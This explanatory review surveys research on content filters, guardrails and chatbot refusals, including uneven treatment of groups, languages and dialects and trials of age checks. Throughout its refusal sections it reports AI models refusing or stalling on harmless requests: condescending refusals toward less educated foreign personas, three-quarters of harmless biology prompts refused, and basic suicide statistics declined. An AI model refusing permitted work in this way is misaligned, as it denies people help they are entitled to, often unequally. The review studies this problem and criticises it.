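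The rates are also far higher than they would be in ordinary text. Among 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged, the guardrails classified only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe. The description of the sample also does not fit the table. If every sentence had set off at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% in each column, but they add up to 77.3% for cisgender mentions, so some sentences must have entered the sample another way. Rerunning the same sentences with "transgender" and "cisgender" swapped would avoid all these difficulties.

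The study's most extreme figures are for sentences mentioning Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, against 26.2% for other regions, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. Stranisci and colleagues give no cause, but their table suggests one. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of these sentences, while the slur list flagged 0.2%. Nearly all of them therefore contained a sexual term, and the guardrails were probably reacting to that. The sentences may come from a narrow set of adult pages, so the figures are very weak evidence about how guardrails treat ordinary sentences about the region.

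Flag rates don't show which flags were mistakes, so the team had two linguistics undergraduates read 500 sentences and say whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their reasons for keeping sentences included practical information (76 sentences) and political viewpoints (54). These percentages suggest a great deal of overblocking, but the team deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the sample has more doubtful cases than flagged text in general. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Their verdicts cover the 500 sentences as a whole, so they don't show that wrong flags were more common for transgender mentions.

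### Commercial moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues tested five content filters that websites can rent, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective API. Between March and August 2024 they sent the filters about five million queries, drawn from four sets of English text that people had labelled.

The services' error rates differed greatly. On one set of online comments, Google's service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones and missed 1.8% of the hateful ones, while Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% and missed 20.9%. Perspective's developer had published that set, which probably helped Perspective. Google's service did worst on text about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of 400 sentences from a partly machine-written dataset, although half of the 400 were harmless.

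The team then replaced a word for a marginalized group with its counterpart for the dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight", in about 35,000 sentence pairs. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score at every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average and "LGBTQ" by only 0.05. Words for Latino and Asian people raised it little or lowered it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The team could not draw a firm conclusion about disabled people because the test sentences hardly mentioned them.

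To see why the services erred, the team hid words one at a time and measured how much the score changed. They then read 928 wrongly flagged sentences. In 27% of Microsoft's errors and 20% of Amazon's, but only 6% of Perspective's, the sentence was neutral and only the identity word had raised the score. Products on sale in 2024 were therefore still making an error that researchers had described years earlier.

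More recent classifiers seem to have a smaller gap between groups in how often they wrongly flag harmless text. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models from Chinese developers in September 2026. They used HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences with agreed answers, and kept the 421 sentence patterns that exist in identical form for seven groups. In a plain comparison, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With identical sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and most of the other gaps in wrong flags disappeared. Much of the original gap came from slurs that a community has reclaimed, which the suite includes only for some groups. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have trained on it and their scores may be inflated.

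### Dialect, slang and reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed language remains difficult for content filters. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) introduced a set of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the posts to four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, and compared the answers with the community's majority view.

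The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the slur against women and worst on the one against Black people, where the highest score was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. WildGuard, a guardrail from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post, but it also flagged almost all the hostile ones. Its makers designed it for requests to chatbots.

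Telling systems about reclaimed language helped some of them, but partly by making them more lenient. When Chance and Chang changed the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google guardrail, to allow reclaimed slurs, its scores fell for hostile posts as well as friendly ones, so it overblocked less but was more likely to miss real abuse. These results come from a small set of posts and from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer ones have since overtaken. The annotators also answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, which a filter in use usually can't verify.

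Content filters differ in how they treat the same word. Fasching and Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania tested them on positive sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". According to the university's Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful anyway, while other systems classified the whole sentence by its sentiment. Either policy is defensible, since an outsider who writes that sentence is still using a slur.

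Filters can flag queer slang even when it contains no slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers on harmless examples. Dolma, the training-data filter that Stranisci and colleagues also tested, flagged 7.81%, and a version of HateBERT retrained on subtle hate speech flagged 31.16%. The paper suggests that the classifiers may be responding to the mainstream, insulting sense of words that queer speakers use as praise. These overblocking rates are not yet evidence of a disparity, because there is no matching figure for other slang, such as sports slang.

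The same tweet rarely exists in two dialects, so researchers usually compare different tweets, sorted by a model that guesses the dialect from the wording. *How AI Fails* (2025) did this with 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. If the two sets also differ in subject or in the amount of swearing, the comparison can't separate those effects from the effect of dialect. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner method in *Who Speaks Matters*. They either added a phrase stating the speaker's background to a text or rewrote the text with features of a dialect, then counted how often a model changed its verdict on whether the text was hateful. Dialect features changed more verdicts than explicit statements did, the share varied with the speaker's ethnicity, and larger models changed their verdicts less often. This method tests for disparity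 between speakers, which most filter tests leave out. But a verdict can change in either direction, so the count shows inconsistency and not which speakers are treated worse.

### Other languages

Filters also work less well outside English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error by running five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. Native speakers had written or validated the sentences in those versions. The study compared harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a post quoting an insult to object to it, with hateful sentences that contain no slur or swear word. The table shows the results for two of the guardrails.

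| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

These systems miss much or most of the hate in Hindi. They also wrongly flag Hindi least often, so an audit that reported only wrong flags would rank it as the language they treat best. PolyGuard wrongly flags more in Arabic than in any other language, and it also misses several times as much hate in Arabic as in Spanish. The Arabic sentences are not unusually obscure, since individual native speakers averaged 86% accuracy across the harmful and harmless ones.

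Better models did not close the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues scored how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the larger one raised the average in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells the kind of detection the paper recommends, based on behaviour instead of vocabulary. However, the test data are public and the authors released their code. They tested the guardrails on hate speech, although the guardrails were built to judge requests to chatbots, so the error rates may be higher than in normal use. None of the eleven languages is truly short of training data, and the gaps for smaller languages are probably larger. In Southeast Asia, for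 example, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng and colleagues, 2026) found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog.

Local data can improve a filter a good deal. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter built for Singapore that covers English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. It outperformed several commercial and open systems across 17 benchmarks, and the Singapore government uses it. Someone has to pay for this work in each language, and speakers of a language with no government or large market behind it may wait a long time for one.

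### Whom filters fail to protect

The newest evidence is clearest for women. In Wang and Song's test, the model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about six other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 classed "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex did not reliably close the gap. The definition left out immigration status, and Hy4 then missed more hate against immigrants than before, with the gap for that group growing from 2.9 points to 6.7.

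This result seems to conflict with Hartmann and colleagues' finding that the commercial services were most accurate on text about women, but the systems and measures were different, and only Wang and Song's figure holds the wording constant. Stranisci and colleagues also found that guardrails flag mentions of women more often than mentions of men. That finding and this result can both be true, since much of that flagging follows sexual vocabulary, and a sentence can express contempt for women without using any.

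Hartmann and colleagues found that most services often missed hate against disabled people, and that some often missed hate against Asian and Latino people. They suspect that the training data contain too few examples of such hate, which would also explain why words for Asian and Latino people barely raised the hate score. A filter trained on few examples of abuse against a group may be less likely to block harmless text about that group but more likely to let abuse through, so a low rate of wrong flags doesn't always mean the filter works well for the group.

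Poor people get less protection as well. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined the same hateful phrases with 125 groups, in more than 1.3 million sentences including harmless controls, and ran them through seven systems. On average, hate about sexual orientation scored 0.82, race 0.79, social class 0.58, and education 0.56. OpenAI's definition of hate names race, religion, disability and several other traits but not class, so its lower score for class may reflect company policy, though the abuse gets through to its targets either way.

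### From flag rates to people

Filter tests measure how often a classifier flags posts, but the harm to users also depends on the platform's decisions. The platform sets the threshold for a flag and chooses whether to delete a flagged post, hide it behind a warning or send it to a moderator. Suppose a queer user writes 200 posts a year, ten of them in the kind of slang that the retrained HateBERT flags 31% of the time. If the platform deletes every flagged post, the user loses about three posts a year. If a moderator restores them within the hour, the user loses very little. The test result is the same in both cases, and only the platform's removal records or its users could show which is closer to what happens.

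Harm from filtering training data is even harder to trace, because a page that a filter discards stays online and its author notices nothing. Any harm appears later, in what the model writes or fails to understand, and it reaches everyone who uses the model. Finding it requires training one model with the filter and one without, as OpenAI did in its test with pictures of CEOs. Few outside researchers could afford this at the scale of a commercial model.

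## Controlled tests of chatbot refusals

A refusal is easier to study than a page missing from training data because the user sees it happen. Most researchers look for speaker disparity with a *persona test*. They put a sentence or short biography describing an invented user before the same question, count how often the chatbot refuses each persona, and compare the results with a control that has no biography.

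Refusal counts vary by chance, because a chatbot can answer a request once and refuse it the next time. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers sent each request to alter a photograph five times under identical conditions. GPT refused more often than Gemini and was less consistent, sometimes refusing and sometimes complying with the same request. If a chatbot's true refusal rate is 4%, a run of 1,000 questions will usually produce between about 28 and 52 refusals, so a small gap between two personas is weak evidence of a real difference without repeated runs.

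Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Some search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and others use a second language model to judge each reply. Many tests for bias discard refusals and score only the content of the answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that such tests cannot detect unequal refusals.

### Education, English and country of origin

The best-known persona test is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). It used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ. The personas differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. One was a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, and another was Alexei, from a "small village in Russia", who wrote in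 broken English about fishing and old cars. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused.

| Persona | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

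Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study at the AAAI conference, a large AI meeting, in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

Claude 3 Opus refused less educated foreign users three times as often as it refused the control, or roughly 130 extra refusals in 1,817 questions. Being less educated made no such difference for Americans, and being foreign made almost none for people with more education. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused no persona more often than the control. The paper's general conclusion that models refuse such users more is therefore based on one model and one combination of traits.

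The refused questions were harmless. When asked which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude told a less educated persona that this was "a personal medical matter" to discuss with a doctor, but it answered the other users correctly. It also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy, Judaism and the 11 September 2001 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those given to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

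In some replies, Claude may have been playing the person in the biography instead of answering them. Asked how to beat inflation, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt was the biography followed by the question, with neither labeled, so Claude may not have understood that the biography described the user. Repeating the test with the biography clearly marked as the user's would show how much of the gap comes from this confusion.

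The less educated foreign personas also received fewer correct answers. In a separate comparison with closely matched biographies, Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. Refusals count as failures in those figures, which explains part of the drop. GPT-4 stayed above 95% for all of them.

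### Stated identity and dialect

A user's stated identity can affect a chatbot's refusals even when it is unrelated to the task. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, whether the person in a photograph was female or male. They varied the user's race and gender in the prompt but kept the photograph and task the same.

*A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the refusal rates for a test that used 630 photographs of single faces. GPT-4V refused 56% of the time for a white transgender persona and 32% for a Native American transgender persona, with the other transgender personas in between. Refusal rates for non-binary personas ranged from 18% to 40%. The model refused far less often for personas described simply as men or women.

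The wording of the prompt complicates this. It asked GPT-4V to complete the persona's own answer, in the form "my response is", with only "female" and "male" as options. The model may have refused because it had to give a binary answer on behalf of a non-binary or transgender person. When the researchers then asked it to explain its classifications, the order changed. It refused about 32% of the time with no persona, and only 23% to 26% of the time on average for transgender personas. The study is good evidence that a stated gender identity can change how often a chatbot refuses, but only weak evidence that transgender people find chatbots less willing to help in general.

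Most people do not tell a chatbot their race, but their English may suggest it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity and dialect using 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. They asked two small open models to respond to each in one sentence. In some prompts the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean". In others the user gave no personal details but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore) or standard American English.

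Of the two models, Qwen3-VL refused nothing. Compared with the stated white persona, Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the stated Black persona and 1.8 points less likely to refuse the stated Singaporean one. Haq and Saldías found that refusals fell to nearly zero when the prompts used dialect, and called this a "dialect jailbreak".

The raw counts support a narrower reading. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which is a natural reply to an unfinished sentence. The stated Black persona received 630 evasions, about 28% of its prompts, compared with 116 for African American English and 95 for standard English with no biography. So most of the difference came from leaving out the biography, and the dialect did not make Gemma more willing to respond than standard English did. Only Singlish, with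 16 evasions, had clearly fewer than the control. Outright refusals were most common for the white persona, which received 15 of the 38.

A real user who gets an evasive answer has to send a second message, which is a small burden unless it happens constantly. It could happen constantly if a chatbot remembers the user's identity from past conversations, since that memory works much like the biographies in this test. Dialect had a different effect from stated identity. Asked about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman, the models spoke vaguely of "legal trouble" or misused campaign funds to the stated Black and Singaporean personas, but told dialect users that he had been to prison. Haq and Saldías leave open whether dialect users lose protection here or get a more accurate answer.

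The result also differs from the pattern in hate-speech classifiers, which tend to flag African American English too often. A classifier scores the words themselves, while Gemma had to carry out an instruction, and the user's phrasing seems to have had little effect on its response.

### Newer models and changing patterns

Persona tests of refusals go back at least to Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. They sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests that it refused inconsistently, such as how people cheat in exams. It refused requests for forbidden information more often when they came from younger, female and Asian-American personas. It refused 76% of right-wing requests from liberal personas and 44% of those from conservative ones, and the pattern reversed for left-wing requests. It also treated users as somewhat more conservative if they supported an American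 football team with conservative fans.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, ran a similar test on more recent models. They built 2,700 user profiles from political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and asked the models questions from national election surveys in the US, Britain and Australia. The models had to answer on a five-point scale. Most models rarely refused, but five refused at least 1% of the time.

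| Model | Refused overall | Most refused topic | Widest gap between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Gaza (59%) | Indigenous 43%, mixed race 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Abortion (72%) | Conservative 26%, politically neutral 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Abortion (23%) | Conservative 13%, liberal 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Abortion (30%) | None above 5 points |
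| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Abortion (17%) | None above 5 points |

Llama 3.1 refused Indigenous personas far more than others, even on subjects unrelated to them. On healthcare, it refused Indigenous personas 24.6% of the time and white personas 5.5%. On Indigenous rights, the rates were similar, at 44% for Indigenous personas and 48% for white ones. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead refused white personas most, at 11.9% and 22.0% respectively.

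A chatbot that declines to pick a side on Gaza may be doing what its makers intended, so a high refusal rate on that question isn't necessarily a loss to the user. Differences between personas are harder to defend because the question is the same. The group that fares worst differs by model: less educated foreigners for Claude 3 Opus, transgender people for GPT-4V, Indigenous people for Llama 3.1 and conservatives for Claude Haiku 5.5. These studies are fairly strong evidence that refusals vary with identity, but they don't show that all chatbots are harder on marginalized users. A result for one model also goes out of date when the maker replaces that model.

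### What invented users leave out

Personas reflect how a researcher or a language model imagines a group. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write five biographies for each group. The Asian-American characters always named the country their families had come from, while the Black and white characters often did not. The women mentioned their gender, but the men did not. When the team compared two sets of biographies for the same race, refusals of requests for forbidden information differed significantly, so wording alone can produce what looks like a group difference. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies exaggerate stereotypes, which may have inflated their results.

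Unlike personas, real users also make spelling mistakes, switch languages, rephrase a question after a refusal or give up. All these tests used English, and most sent a single message. The tests can therefore show that a model reacts to a signal about the user, but not how many refusals a real Indigenous or less educated user meets in a month, or how much harm those refusals do. To measure this, researchers would need volunteers from each group to put the same requests to a chatbot from their own accounts and in their own words.

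None of the persona tests described so far varied disability or income. Education is a partial proxy for poverty, but there is no comparable evidence on whether chatbots refuse disabled users more often than other users who make the same request.

### Requests about groups

Subject disparity is easier to test, because the group appears in the request itself. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open models, which anyone can download, through four public sets of prompts, producing more than seven million replies. Two language models then sorted each reply into a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The main measures are:

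over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | toxic prompt)

A chatbot overblocks when it refuses harmless prompts and underblocks when it answers toxic ones. The raw data had a flaw that affects any comparison between groups. A model refuses toxic prompts more often than harmless ones, so a group that appears in more toxic prompts will seem to attract more refusals. For example, a model might refuse 60% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about group A are toxic, the model refuses 49% of all prompts about that group. If only 20% of the prompts about group B are toxic, it refuses 16%. The raw rates differ threefold even though the model treats both groups the same.

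Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts. For a group *C*, with *t* standing for harmless or toxic:

adjusted refusal rate = Σ P(refusal | *C*, *t*) × P(*t*)

Here P(*t*) is the share of each kind of prompt in the whole test set. With half the prompts toxic, both groups in the example come out at 32.5%. The difference between the raw and adjusted rates comes from the mix of prompts. In the real data this difference was small, at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B. One of the paper's tables labels positive differences as "over-protection" of a group, but under the paper's formula they measure only the effect of the uneven mix.

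Over-refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation across models (−0.032). Four models varied widely on one of the test sets.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Raising the threshold of a single system trades one error for the other, but Qwen did well on both and Airavata, a model built for Hindi, did badly on both. A company that defends frequent refusals as necessary for safety would therefore have to show that its model could not do better on both counts. The correlation is less certain than it looks, because the two judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on what counted as an unsafe answer (0.356), and such noise pulls any correlation towards zero.

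Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.61% of all harmless prompts in the set. The older Llama 3 8B refused a message that included "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish". A Jewish user is much more likely than anyone else to write that sentence, so in this case refusing prompts about a group directly affects its own members. The prompts come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Many of the statements contain no request, so the refusal rates may not carry over to ordinary questions.

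Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well from abuse. Their figures support this for one model, Airavata, which complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities and at most 5.66% of those about any other group. In most of the other models, disabled people fared about as well as everyone else, and DeepSeek R1 7B complied less often with toxic prompts about mental disability than with those about any other group. The wider claim needs better evidence, especially since Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial content filters often missed hate against disabled people.

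For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 abusive requests with a blank for the target, filled it with 41 groups, and sent the results to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All three models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim, and they also frequently refused abuse of Mexicans. They refused least often for Americans, Canadians, French people and Taoists. Gemini and Llama refused abuse of transgender people more often than abuse of men or women in general, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

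Marginalized groups mostly got more protection in these tests. Women were the exception, since abuse of women went through about as easily as abuse of men. That fits Wang and Song's finding that newer classifiers miss more hate against women than against other groups. The results also suggest that the same sensitivity may give Jewish people both better protection from abuse and more refusals of harmless messages.

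### Topics that some people need more

A chatbot that refuses to discuss a subject with anyone will show no disparity between speakers in a persona test, but it still burdens people who need the subject more often. In England and Wales, 17.3% of disabled women aged 16 to 59 had experienced domestic abuse in the past year, compared with 7.0% of other women, according to the Office for National Statistics in *Disability and crime, UK* (2019). In the 2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 41% of LGBTQ high school students had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 13% of their classmates. If each student who had considered suicide asked a chatbot about it once, and the chatbot refused one question in five, it would turn away about 8% of LGBTQ students and fewer than 3% of the others.

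The same students are most at risk from a harmful answer, so it matters whether a chatbot can tell risky questions from safe ones. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones, but Gemini often declined even requests for basic statistics. All three were inconsistent in the middle of the range, where a worried person's questions are likely to fall. The models tested are older than those in use now.

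Researchers have done less testing on sexual and reproductive health. The ovulation question that Claude 3 Opus refused is one example, from one persona. In the test by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the three closed models refused survey questions about abortion policy more than those on any other topic, and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused them 72% of the time. But a model that won't give an opinion on the law may still explain where to find a clinic. Researchers could settle this by asking the current models ordinary health questions, such as how long after sex emergency contraception works, alongside equally factual questions about other parts of the body.

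Over-refusal on a single subject can be very high even in recent models. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured refusals of biology research prompts, including a harmless tier. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, and three other Anthropic models refused about a third. The median for American models from other companies was 1.7%. The refusals followed a few fixed templates, which suggests a policy filter rather than case-by-case judgement. These rates are broken down by model, not by user. The gap between companies is far larger than most of the gaps between personas, so the choice of chatbot may matter more to a biology student than anything the chatbot can tell about them. A student who can afford only one chatbot, or whose university licenses only one, has no easy way round a refusal.

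### Describing faces to blind people

In 2023, Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing a version of GPT-4 that could describe photographs. Hill (2023) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Worries About What Its Chatbot Will Say About People's Faces* that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, had enjoyed learning what people in pictures looked like until the app began to obscure their faces. OpenAI feared that the model would identify strangers without the consent that some privacy laws require, and that it would make unreliable judgements about people's gender or emotions.

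The restriction was the same for everyone, but sighted users lost almost nothing by it. OpenAI accepted this point in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which described how much testers valued descriptions of their relatives and said the company was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone. This would keep the protection against identifying strangers and drop a part of the rule that added little to it.

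Newer evidence suggests that refusals to describe people now depend mostly on the model. *VISTA* (2026) compared six models on pictures of people from five ethnic groups. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, refused at most 1.6% of the time for any group, and three open models refused at most 2.2%. The other two refused much more often, and their refusal rates varied by ethnic group.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
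|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

Both models refused most often when the person in the picture was Asian, so a blind user with an Asian family would get fewer descriptions from either model than one with a Black family. Many of Qwen2-VL's refusals were objections to judging people by appearance, so some of the questions may have asked for more than a plain description. The test did not include blind users or show how the models behave in an app such as Be My Eyes, whose makers can give the model their own instructions.

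### Users for whom the usual limits are too loose

A uniform limit can also be too weak for some people. Most people can reasonably ask how much of a sleeping pill is dangerous, but the answer could endanger someone who is suicidal. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a test built around such cases. It has 157 user profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 requests that are safe to answer for most people but not for the person profiled. The safety score is the share of these requests that a model refuses. The researchers also paired 429 requests with an ordinary profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record, and counted how many the model fulfilled.

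The 18 models refused only 18.6% of the risky requests on average. The refusal rate for the ordinary profile is 100% minus the percentage of requests fulfilled, so the two rates are directly comparable.

| Model | Refused when risky for the user | Refused for an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2% | 38.0% |
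| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

On average, telling a model that the user was depressed, pregnant or recovering from alcoholism made practically no difference to whether it refused. Most models applied nearly the same rule to everyone, which did little for the people most at risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did adapt to the user, but it also refused three in ten requests from people with no particular risk. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) extends this approach to models that read images, using profiles that combine traits such as disability or substance use with settings such as an emergency.

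U-SafeBench rewards refusals that a persona test would count as discrimination. In one of its risky requests, a person with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita, and a model scores a point by refusing. Many adults with depression would object to a shopping assistant that would not sell them tequila. The test also has no harmless requests from people with the risky profiles, so a model that refused every request from anyone who mentioned depression, including one for a train timetable, would get a perfect safety score on those profiles and lose nothing on helpfulness.

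Researchers could easily add those requests by writing, for each profile, some that are dangerous for that person and some that are not, then checking whether the model separates them. Deciding which requests are dangerous is harder, because it means weighing a person's safety against their right to make their own choices. In and colleagues left that decision to annotators and a language model, but people who live with depression, addiction or an eating disorder could reasonably expect a say in it.

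## Trials of age checks

A service that sets different limits for children, as ChatGPT does, first has to work out who is a child. Testers can measure errors in age checks more exactly than a chatbot's refusals, because each person tested has a true age to compare with the result. Australia funded a trial of age checks before its age limit took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, ran the trial and published the results in August 2025.

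### How the three methods work

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C Age Verification* (2025) divides age verification into three stages. The system first finds a date of birth in a reliable source, such as a passport or an official database. It then checks that the date belongs to the user, often by comparing the photo on the document with a live picture. Finally, it passes on only what the service needs to know, such as "over 16". Someone with no document fails at the first stage, and someone who no longer resembles their photo may fail at the second.

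Age estimation needs no document. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, facial age estimation software takes a picture, turns the face into a set of numbers, and feeds them to a model trained on faces of known age, which returns an age or an age range. The software does not identify the person, which is the main privacy argument for it. Some companies apply the same idea to voices or hand movements.

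Age inference uses facts other than a date of birth. The system collects them from trusted sources, links them to the user, and works out which ages they fit. Someone with a mortgage is almost certainly an adult. Other clues, such as when a person is online, are less conclusive.

### Why a limit for children reaches adults

A website can't tell by sight that someone is old enough, as a shopkeeper often can, so a platform with a minimum age of 16 has to check everyone whose age it doesn't already know. It can exempt people who opened their accounts 17 years ago, but it has no such history for new users.

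The safety margin then sends more people to a second check. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a service for over-18s that admits people who look 21 or older, turns away those who look under 15, and sends everyone else to a second check. It describes the uncertain zone as two or three years on either side of the limit, but its summary table shows a wider one. For a limit of 16, wrong admissions become rare only at an estimated age of 19 or 20, and wrong rejections only at 12 or 13.

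In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how such a margin affects adults. NIST tests any algorithm that a developer submits. The table shows results from the August 2025 update of the report for one of the more accurate algorithms, from the company Regula, with an age limit of 18. The last column gives calculated results for flawless software with the same pass marks.

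| Pass mark | Under-18s let in | Adults sent to a second check | Adults sent by flawless software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

The adult figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, while the figures for minors give more weight to older teenagers. With a pass mark of 25, even flawless software stops every adult aged 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 ages counted. Nearly all the inconvenience therefore comes from the margin between 18 and the pass mark, not from the software's mistakes. Better software helps these adults only if the service lowers its pass mark.

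### Australia's results at 16

The Australian trial tested face estimation on school students and on "mystery shoppers", people recruited to try the systems. The best systems had average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years, according to its summary. In the combined results from six providers for a minimum age of 16, the average error was 2.7 years for 16-year-olds and 2.4 for 17-year-olds.

| Actual age | Tests | Let in | Stopped |
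|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| 15 | 374 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 16 | 770 | 86.1% | 13.9% |
| 17 | 901 | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
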